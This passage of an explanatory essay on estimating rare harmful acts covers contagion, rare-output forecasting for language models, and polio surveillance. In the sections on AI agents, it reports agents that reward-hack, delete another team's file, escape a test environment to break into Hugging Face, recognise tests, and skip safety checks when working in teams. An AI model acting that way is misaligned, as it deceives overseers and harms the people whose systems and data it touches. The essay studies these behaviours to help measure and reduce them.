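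The scale argument depends on the number of independent chances for the harm to occur. If AI systems each had their own safeguards and an independent 5% chance of a leak, 59 of them would bring the chance of at least one leak to 95%. If they all had the same weakness, the chance would still be 5%. A defender of the argument therefore needs a large number of agents whose reasons and opportunities don't all depend on the same thing.

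A shared condition and an uncertain rate are the same to the person doing the reasoning. We could describe the example as a 5% chance that p is 1 in 5,000 for each of a million users and a 95% chance that p is zero, without changing the arithmetic.

Agents are exchangeable for you if your probabilities depend only on how many of them act, not on which ones. If all you know about a million users is that they have the same tool, they are exchangeable for you. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if your beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no events are exchangeable, you reason as if each event were a toss of the same biased coin and you didn't know the bias. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes this as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. A million users are usually close enough to an endless series for the result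 to apply.

If you don't know the coin's bias, the tosses are not independent for you, because each one is evidence about the next. In the million-agent example, the chance that a particular user does the act is about 1 in 138,000. If you learn that another user has done it, the chance for this one rises to 1 in 20,000, about seven times as high. This is true even if the two users have never heard of each other, because the first case makes higher values of p more believable.

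The equivalence holds within a single period. Over several periods, it matters why the agents are linked. If each year brings a fresh 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in twenty years is 64%. If instead there is a 5% chance that p is permanently high and a 95% chance that it is permanently zero, the chance of a leak in twenty years is still only about 5%. So it is reasonable to expect a leak eventually if the uncertainty is about conditions that keep changing, but much less reasonable if it is about human nature.

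Agents can also be linked in a way that makes an act more likely. If 100 conspirators draw lots to choose one assassin, each has a 1% chance of being chosen, the expected number of assassins is 1, and the chance of at least one is 100%. If each had the same 1% chance independently, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Drawing lots takes coordination, which strangers with the same software don't usually have.

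### Imitation after a first case

Imitation also links people's choices, as the copycat tamperings after the Tylenol poisonings suggest. Its effect on the scale argument depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix the number of people who would act without any example, imitation adds to the total number of acts. But if we fix the average number of acts, imitation makes it less likely that any will occur, because more of them depend on somebody else going first.

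*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) estimated that in the United States, a mass killing with firearms, meaning one with four or more people killed, makes another more likely for 13 days on average and leads to at least 0.3 further incidents. Those lead to more in turn, so at that minimum, one spontaneous mass killing results in about 1.4 incidents in total, counting the first (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on).

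Now suppose that the average for some act is one a year.

| Further acts that each act leads to | Spontaneous acts per year | Chance of at least one act | Average acts per spontaneous act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |

When imitation is strong, most years pass without an act, but a year with one is likely to have many more. If each act led to more than one other, the number could keep growing until something stopped it. A long quiet period is therefore less reassuring than it would be if people acted independently, because it shows that first acts are rare but not how many more would follow one.

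Researchers disagree about how much contagion there is. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a review of the evidence, reports that Lankford and Tomek, using a different definition and model, found no more clustering of mass killings than chance would produce. Another group found that shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. But *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* compares Lankford and Tomek's model and a contagion model with data on 232 mass killings from 2006 to 2013. More killings occurred in the few days after a previous one than Lankford and Tomek's model predicts, and the contagion model fits the data significantly better.

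I think the clustering is probably real, but it doesn't prove imitation.

A shared cause lasting a week or two could also bunch killings together, just as a leaked trick would bunch misuse. Even if Towers and colleagues are right, 0.3 further incidents per killing is too few for one killing to start an epidemic.

Other acts may be easier to copy. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) distinguishes between coverage that incites others to attack and coverage that teaches later attackers what earlier ones did. Incitement raises the share of people who want to do the act, and learning raises the share who can. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarizes the work of the criminologist Ray Surette, who concluded that copycat crime is more common when the crime is a means to something else, such as money, and the media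 supply usable instructions. It is rarer in expressive violence, where motivation is the limiting factor.

If that is right, we should expect much more copying of a profitable AI scam than of an attack meant to kill as many people as possible. A scammer who sees a working method already wants the money and now has the instructions, while most people who see the details of a massacre don't want to repeat it. Imitation also matters less to the total harm when an act could kill millions, because the first act might do most of the harm.

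### AI agents that leave the checking to others

People use the scale argument for good acts too, such as when they argue that at least one of nine engineers working on a system will surely notice a dangerous fault. If each engineer had an independent 50% chance of testing the whole system, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one did. But people who know that others are present may each leave the job to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In that case, the chance that any one person checks falls as the group grows.

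Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among AI agents. One task asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patients' safety and cost. The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, with one manager and eight coders who each wrote part of the program. All nine agents ran on the same AI model.

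With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. No agent was trying to hurt patients, but the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the average gap across all five models shrank from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

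That is fairly strong evidence for diffusion of responsibility in this task, although another AI model identified the behaviors from the agents' transcripts, and that model knew how each program had performed. The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Most teams again did worse than single agents, by 12 to 17 points, but the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task, had the smallest in this one, at 3 points.

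Adding a group chat or having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was having the manager write a safety document and putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. In the two software tasks, they compared one agent with a fixed team of nine, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the number of agents and how much from dividing up the work.

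Either way, it would have been a mistake to calculate from how often a single agent checks its work that at least one of nine agents almost certainly would, because the individual rate changed when the agent joined a team. In this way, adding agents can also make harm more likely without making it more likely that one of them is malicious.

### When near-certainty survives

None of this refutes the scale argument, but it does make the average rate the wrong number to test it with. A better test multiplies the lowest plausible rate by N. If the result is well above 3, we can be almost certain that somebody does the act, however uncertain we are about how much higher the rate might be.

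The margin is there partly because the lowest plausible rate is also a judgment. If there is a 10% chance that the true p is far below that rate, the chance of at least one act may be as low as 90%, no matter how many acts the calculation predicts.

The same test also works when people don't act independently, as long as the lowest plausible rate is the rate under the least favorable conditions. In the example of the leaked trick, that is the rate in a year without a leak. If 50 people a year would get past the safeguards on their own, somebody almost certainly misuses the system, and a leak affects only how many others join in. If nobody would, the expected count without a leak is zero and the argument fails, even though the average is 10.

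Even the lowest rate in Dyck and colleagues' range means about 70 frauds among 1,000 large firms, which is easily enough to justify believing that corporate fraud occurs. For engineered epidemics, the expected count is only about 0.14 a year even at the top of Righetti's range, which is far too low to justify believing that one occurs.

In Bostrom's example of easy nuclear bombs, about 8,000 people would be willing to destroy a city. If that figure is a thousand times too high, there are still eight, and somebody would almost certainly do it. If it is 10,000 times too high, the expected number is 0.8, and an attack is only slightly more likely than not.

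At the lowest rate in the million-agent example, 1 in 10 billion, an expected count of 3 would require 30 billion agents. There aren't that many people, so the argument passes only if we can show that p can't be that low. A count of similar acts could show this. Without one, people who are certain that somebody does the act have usually assumed that the lowest rates are impossible.

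## Rare behavior of one AI model over many queries

Researchers can measure how often one AI model gives a harmful response instead of assuming how low the rate could be. They can send the model thousands of queries (the questions or instructions a user might type) and repeat the same query as often as they like. Here, N is the number of queries, which can reach billions a day across deployed models, and p is the chance that a query produces the harmful response.

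A developer can usually test only hundreds or thousands of queries before a release. If one query in a million produces the harmful response, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a billion user queries would produce it about 1,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures from tests in which none occur.

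### How risk adds up across queries

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful response on the next try. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful response. They can estimate this by sampling many responses to the query and counting the harmful ones. It takes less computation to calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's word-by-word probabilities.

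Suppose users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and each query gets one response. The chance of at least one harmful response, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

This is the scale argument's formula with a separate p for each query. Independence is a safer assumption here than for people, because a chatbot answering one user normally has no access to its answers to others.

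A few queries usually account for most of the risk. If 9,990 of 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the behavior and the other ten each have a 1 in 10 chance, the chance that at least one query produces it is 65%. Without those ten queries, it would be 0.1%. Forecasting the risk of a release therefore mostly means forecasting how likely the riskiest queries are to produce the behavior.

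### Extending a line from ten queries

The worst of 100,000 queries is usually worse than the worst of 1,000, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
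4. Fit a straight line to those ten points and extend it to smaller shares, such as 1 in 100,000.

We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the highest values fall close to a line on a plot like this. Elicitation scores are not guaranteed to follow this pattern, so Jones and colleagues had to test whether they do.

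Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries, using two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 from the tenth riskiest test query to the riskiest, so the line adds another 0.69 for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. A developer who looked at one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would have about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful one. But if users send 100,000 queries, the line predicts five to six harmful responses on average and a more than 99% chance of at least one. The riskiest 100 of those queries account for nearly 80% of the expected harmful responses.

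### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training.

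The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal method), and this forecast was too low in 72% of cases. Ordinary queries largely determine the shape of that curve, and they are a poor guide to the worst queries. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

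The line's forecasts were off by about fiftyfold on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these misses would not have mattered much in practice, because the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was always below 0.02.

A tenfold error can still change whether we should expect the behavior at all. If every elicitation probability in the invented example were a tenth of what the line predicts, the chance of at least one harmful response among 100,000 queries would fall from above 99% to a little over 40%.

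Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of the information. In some cases, no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing it, but at least one query in the simulated deployment did. The line predicted this in 75% of those cases.

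All these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. The method is more durable, but it relies on the test queries coming from the same source as the queries users will send. Jones and colleagues point out that people may use a new model for different things, and that adversaries may change their queries once they see what the model refuses. They also never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would have meant running a billion queries.

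### When the test set lacks the worst kind of query

The forecasts can fail even when the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to toxic prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

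This can happen when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest. In an experiment with a secret password, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them.

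If a forecast that tends to be too low still predicts many harmful responses, it is good evidence that some will occur, but a prediction of none should reassure the developer much less.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model so that its worst failures fell closer to the line, which cut the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold in the password experiment. The training needed a safeguard because without one, the forecast still improved but the model became more dangerous, with its highest chance of leaking the password rising from about 11% to more than 50%.

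Other researchers make the rare behavior easier to observe instead of extending a line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a case.

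Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. They work in stages, for example by finding the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of responses, then searching near those prompts for the most extreme tenth again. Four such stages reach a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers changed the procedure, so they warn against treating the estimates as rates in ordinary use.

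### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a model behaves in some way in ordinary use, a developer needs the queries that people actually send. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model and replacing the last reply with one written by the new model. Another AI model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. After the release, OpenAI can run the same check on real conversations to see how accurate the estimates were.

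Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2 after release.

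We should expect a popular chatbot to produce the behavior at either the forecast rate or the true rate. Three cases would be expected in about 180,000 replies at the forecast rate and in about 8,500 at the true rate, and a popular chatbot writes far more replies than that. But the error greatly changes the estimate of how many people the behavior affects, because a billion replies would include 17,000 cases at the forecast rate and 352,000 at the true rate.

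For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

Flaws in the simulation mattered more than changes in what users typed, which Jones and colleagues had worried about. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for ordinary conversations over a few months, but we can't infer from it how quickly a determined attacker would adapt.

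OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. So we can be practically certain that some behaviors occur even though they are too rare for a simulation of this size to measure, provided we have other reasons to think their rate isn't far lower still.

### How often AI agents cheat

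AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, misbehave often enough that researchers can count the cases. A common form is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good result instead of doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

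The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. If runs are independent and each has the model's average chance of cheating, they imply the following:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Cases expected in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | About 373 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | About 36 | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | About 15 | 186 |
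| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | About 3 | 628 |

A company that runs any of these agents a few thousand times on similar tasks can be almost certain that some runs will involve cheating. Since this is true of all the agents, it doesn't help the company choose between them, but their cheating rates do. The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which could determine whether a person can check every suspicious result.

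An average over scenarios can also hide large differences between them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests, and other companies might see none. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit research institute, cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of programming tasks.

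The measured rate also depends on how carefully someone checks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity puzzles and had every run audited individually. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs were passes that involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined from the same benchmark. The two audits covered different runs, so better detection may explain only part of the gap. NIST cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected, not how any model behaves in general.

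The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also treats its counts of cheating as lower limits, because the AI monitor that searches the records may miss some cases. In the terms used for corporate fraud, the monitor's detection probability, d, is below 1. But investigators of AI agents can at least reread the full record of what the agent did, which company auditors rarely have.

Instructions also change the rate. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

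We can't infer from these rates how often an agent will do something much more serious. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That was also reward hacking, but it would be a mistake to assume that agents do this as often as they delete a colleague's file.

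### Why nobody can sample people this way

To measure people as Jones and colleagues measured models, a researcher would need to know the chance that a particular person poisons a stranger's child this Halloween. But each person lives through that evening only once, and if they poison no one, there is no record of how likely they were to do it. With a model, the researcher can calculate from its word probabilities that a harmful answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance, even when the model refuses.

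Researchers can also provoke a model into giving a harmful answer thousands of times and delete the results, but they can't let people carry out attacks to see how many would. Undercover operations may create some of the plots they uncover, and surveys are a very poor guide to how many people will act, as Jenkins's calculation showed.

Suppose a researcher nevertheless scored 1,000 people on their willingness to commit mass murder and extended a line through the ten highest scores. The forecast would be useful only if the one person in 100 million who would do it were a more extreme version of the highest scorers. If that person is of a different kind, the forecast fails for the same reason it did for the password attacks. A developer can keep adding new kinds of queries to a model's test, but a researcher has no comparable way to include the rare murderer in a survey.

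Models, like people, can behave differently when they recognize a test. Someone answering a questionnaire about violence always knows that it is a questionnaire, but developers can partly avoid this problem with models by testing them on replayed conversations. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, while it classified almost all the material from some traditional tests that way.

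When a harm requires a person to act, even a perfect measurement of the model wouldn't show how often people would do so. If safeguards fail for one dangerous request in 1,000, and users make 100,000 such requests, about 100 requests will get a harmful answer. Ten of the people who receive those answers might intend to use them, or all of them might be curious students, and we can't find out which by sending the model more queries.

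## What silence and confirmed cases should change: lessons from epidemiology

We can ask how many harmful acts we should have heard about by now, even though we can't observe the same person in the same situation a thousand times. The answer depends on d, the chance that an act becomes known to us. People who are certain that someone does the act but can't point to a case must think d is small, while people who take the lack of cases as a sign that nobody does it must think d is large.

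Suppose we expect x acts this year, and each has the same independent chance, d, of coming to our attention. We then expect to hear of d times x acts, and the chance of hearing of none is:

P(no known acts) ≈ e^(−dx)

If x is 1,000 and d is 0.3, we expect to hear of 300 acts, and the chance of hearing of none is about 1 in 10^130. A large N can therefore count against the scale argument as well as for it, because it also raises the number of acts we should hear about. Someone who still expects 1,000 acts and explains the silence by secrecy has to accept a d of about 0.003 or less. At 0.003, we would expect to hear of three acts, and the chance of hearing of none is 5%. A d that low is easy to believe for students who let a chatbot write a paragraph of an essay, but much harder to believe for fatal poisonings.

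### What a silent year does to the estimate

In the example with one million agents, where p could be anywhere from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one act in a year was 38%. Now suppose that the year passes and we hear of nothing. If nobody did the act, silence was certain (leaving false reports aside), so Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

P(no acts, given silence) = P(no acts) / P(silence)

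The chance of no acts was 62.5%. With a d of 0.3, the chance of silence, averaged over the possible values of p, was 71.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives an 88% chance, given silence, that nobody did the act. That leaves a 12% chance that somebody did it without our hearing of it.

| Detection probability, d | Chance that somebody acted in the silent year | Average number of acts to expect next year |
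|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 34% | 4.9 |

Before the silent year, the expected number of acts was 7.2. If d is 0.3, the year of silence cuts that number by a factor of about 20, but it cuts the chance of at least one act by a factor of only 3. This is because most of the 7.2 came from very high values of p, and if p were that high, there would almost certainly have been some news. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against many people doing the act than against anyone doing it.

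With a billion agents and the same range for p, the chance of at least one act starts at 87%. A silent year lowers it to 38% if d is 0.3, and to 71% if d is 0.01. The larger population still makes the act more likely after a silent year, but by much less than if we ignored the silence.

These figures treat d as known. Suppose instead that d is equally likely to be 0, because nobody is looking in the right place, or 0.6. The average is still 0.3, but in the million-agent example silence now lowers the 38% only to 25%, because the silence is partly evidence that nobody is looking in the right place. Delays in reporting also weaken the evidence from silence. If an act usually takes a year to come out, three quiet months after the release of a new tool are little evidence that no act has occurred.

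### What a first case changes

One confirmed case settles the existence claim, but how many other cases it implies depends on d. In the million-agent example, if d is 0.3 and we hear of exactly one act in a year, we should expect about 3 acts in total, and there is a 30% chance that the one we know about is the only one. If d is 0.01, we should expect about 42 acts, and the chance that there was only one is below 2%. (Dividing one case by 0.01 would suggest 100 acts, but the example allows for at most 100 expected acts a year, which pulls the average down.)

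The case also makes the lowest rates much less likely. At a d of 0.3, the chance that p is below 1 in 10 million drops from 50% to about 3%. But the expected number of acts next year also drops, from 7.2 to 3.3, because if p were in the highest band, we would have expected to hear of about twelve cases, not one. A single case may therefore be evidence against an epidemic, unless there is good reason to think that d is very small.

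All of this assumes that the case is real. When an act is very rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did among the apparent double votes. *The First Positive*, an article on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives a false alarm for one in every 13,000 healthy people, about 95% of positive results are wrong. Investigators should therefore check the first reported case of a very rare act more carefully than the hundredth.

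### The rule of three

Surgeons have a similar problem when none of their patients has had a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* in response to surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had presented in 1983: if an event hasn't happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The approximation is good when n is above 30.

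The rule follows from the 95% threshold of three expected acts, because the chance of seeing no events is 5% when np is 3. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can therefore rule out a death rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1 in 200.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that p is the same in each, that somebody would have noticed the event, and that future cases will resemble past ones. If people notice only a share d of the events, the limit becomes 3/(dn).

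Joel Best's search found no child killed or seriously injured by a stranger's Halloween treat in more than fifty years. With 30 million homes handing out treats each year, fifty years make 1.5 billion trials, so the upper limit on the rate of such harm is 3 divided by 1.5 billion, or 1 in 500 million. If the newspapers Best searched would have reported only half of such cases, the limit is 1 in 250 million.

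The number of homes doesn't matter if we only want to know how many such cases to expect in the whole country. Fifty years without one put the limit at 3/50, or 0.06 a year, whether there are 3 million homes or 30 million. A long record of silence therefore limits the expected count however large N is, as long as conditions stay the same. A short record limits it much less. If a tool has been available for one year and nobody has heard of a certain act, the limit is 3 acts a year if every act would have become known, and 10 a year if d is 0.3. A single year of silence therefore can't rule out an expected count of 3 a year, which would make at least one act a year almost certain.

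The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Suppose 1,500 people have had a tool for a year and none has done the act.

| Method | Value of p | Acts to expect from a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from the rule of three | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| Average, if every p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand | 1 in 1,500 | 670 |
| Average, starting from the range in the million-agent example | 1 in 147,000 | 7 |

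The evidence is the same in every row. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using an upper limit as a precaution, because that can backfire when the number is used in a further calculation. It recommends stating our prior beliefs about p and then working with the whole range of values that remain plausible. This is better than relying on 3/n, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between people who started with different beliefs. After 1,500 quiet trials, the average in the third row has barely changed from its starting value of 1 in 138,000.

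### Polio that paralyzes nobody

Epidemiologists often have to decide whether a disease is absent or just undetected, and polio is one of the hardest cases. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) puts the share of wild poliovirus infections that cause paralysis in people with no immunity at about 1 in 200 for type 1, 1 in 2,000 for type 2 and 1 in 1,000 for type 3. Health authorities who watch only for paralysis therefore have a probability d of at most 0.005 of detecting each infection, and even 600 type 1 infections would have a 5% chance of paralyzing nobody.

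On May 28, 2013, testing revealed wild poliovirus in a seven-week-old sewage sample from Rahat, a Bedouin town in southern Israel. The country had been free of wild polio transmission since 1988. *Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population* (Yaari, Kaliner and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers went back to earlier samples and found the virus in one from February 6. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* reports that 87 of 220 samples from 79 sites across the country had tested positive by September 1.

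Sewage samples couldn't show how many people were carrying the virus, so health workers also collected stool samples, mostly from healthy children. In July 2013, 51 of 895 samples from Bedouin children under ten contained the virus. Yaari and colleagues fitted a model of transmission to these surveys and estimated that 42% of Bedouin children under ten in southern Israel had caught it by the end of 2014, with a 95% interval of 22% to 65%. The central estimate amounts to more than 20,000 children, but no one in Israel developed paralysis from polio.

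The vaccine explains why no one was paralyzed. Since 2005 Israel had used only the injected vaccine, which protects people from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut and spreading. If one infection in 200 had caused paralysis, there would have been more than 100 cases. By the rule of three, no cases among 20,000 infections means a rate of at most about 1 in 7,000. *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses* happens to cite the same figure for how many infections it would have taken in that outbreak for doctors watching for paralysis to notice one. The vaccine made the disease less harmful but also much harder to detect, so anyone still assuming a rate of 1 in 200 would have concluded from the absence of patients that the virus was absent.

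In New York in 2022, by contrast, there was a single patient, an unvaccinated young adult from Rockland County who became paralyzed in June. *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis* (Link-Gelles, Lutterloh and colleagues, 2022) describes the search that followed. Laboratories tested 260 wastewater samples, some of which the state had collected earlier to monitor COVID-19, and 21 contained poliovirus. One of those 21 dated from 25 days before the patient's first symptoms.

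In *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance*, Larsen, Hill and colleagues (2024) estimated from this one patient that about 6,800 people had caught the virus. They assumed that it paralyzes one in 2,000 unvaccinated people it infects, and that vaccinated people were as likely to catch it as unvaccinated people. Their 95% interval, 6,632 to 7,023, is far too narrow. At 1 in 2,000, the first paralysis has a 5% chance of occurring within about 100 infections of unvaccinated people and a 5% chance of taking about 6,000 or more. A first case can therefore be good evidence of many other infections but very weak evidence of whether there are hundreds or thousands.

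### How many quiet years are enough

The usual standard for declaring a region free of polio is three years without a case. This standard draws heavily on *Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (Eichner and Dietz, 1996), which simulated a population of 200,000. After two years without a paralytic case, the chance that the virus was still spreading could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% sure that the virus was gone, and even after five years the chance that it was still spreading could be between 0.1% and 1%.

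That simulation assumed that doctors would detect every case of paralysis. Kalkowska and colleagues modeled particular places with more realistic surveillance, and the time needed for 95% confidence varied widely. For the type 1 virus, it was about 5 months in Tajikistan after a large outbreak and a rapid vaccination campaign. In northwestern Nigeria, it was 15 months for type 1 and 3 years and 9 months for type 3. In Israel, testing sewage cut the time from 15 months to 11.

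In 2017 Vallejo and colleagues reported a 22% chance of at least three years between successive polio cases in a population of 10,000, even with perfect detection. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018), in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, rebuilt the model and got much lower figures. They also pointed out that the 22% applies only to simulations in which at least two cases occurred. Officials need to know how likely it is that the virus is still present after three years without a case, and that also depends on how likely three such years are if the virus has gone. Believers in the scale argument overlook this when they respond to a lack of cases by saying that a long silence is possible even if the act is happening. They are right that it is possible, but a long silence is usually more likely if the act isn't happening.

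Nigeria provides a test of these methods against a known outcome. In July 2016, after 23 months without a detection, the type 1 virus reappeared in the northeastern state of Borno. Its closest match among earlier samples was a distant relative from 2013, so it had probably been spreading undetected for years. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) asked how confident officials should have been, just before it reappeared, that the virus was gone.

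They started with surveillance sensitivity, which is the chance that the whole system finds the virus in a given month if it is present at some minimum level. They set that level at one infected child in 100,000 in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts. Paralysis surveillance finds an infection only if the child becomes paralyzed, someone reports it, staff collect good stool samples and the laboratory detects the virus. Sewage testing depends on a similar chain of steps, and on average only 3% of a district's people lived within 5 km of a sampling site in use. They multiplied the chances along each chain and combined the two methods across districts, which gave a sensitivity of 5% to 9% a month.

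Suppose the chance of detecting the virus, if it was still there, was 7% every month. The chance of missing it 23 months in a row is 0.93^23, or 19%. If we start with even odds, the chance that the virus has gone rises to 1 / (1 + 0.19), or 84%. The full model, which also allows for the virus returning from abroad, gave 85%, with a range of 77% to 90%. Somebody who started 90% sure that the virus was still there would end up about 63% sure. By August 2020, when officials declared Nigeria free of wild polio, the model's figure for the chance that the virus had gone had reached 98%.

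The model's 85% chance that the virus had gone left a 15% chance that it remained, so the reappearance doesn't refute the model. The reappearance is much stronger evidence against an earlier analysis that Nightingale and colleagues cite. Using data up to March 2015, that analysis estimated an 84% chance of elimination and a more than 99% chance that, if the virus remained, somebody would find a case by the end of the year. Nobody found one in that time. The estimate for elimination was reasonable, but the analysis had overestimated d.

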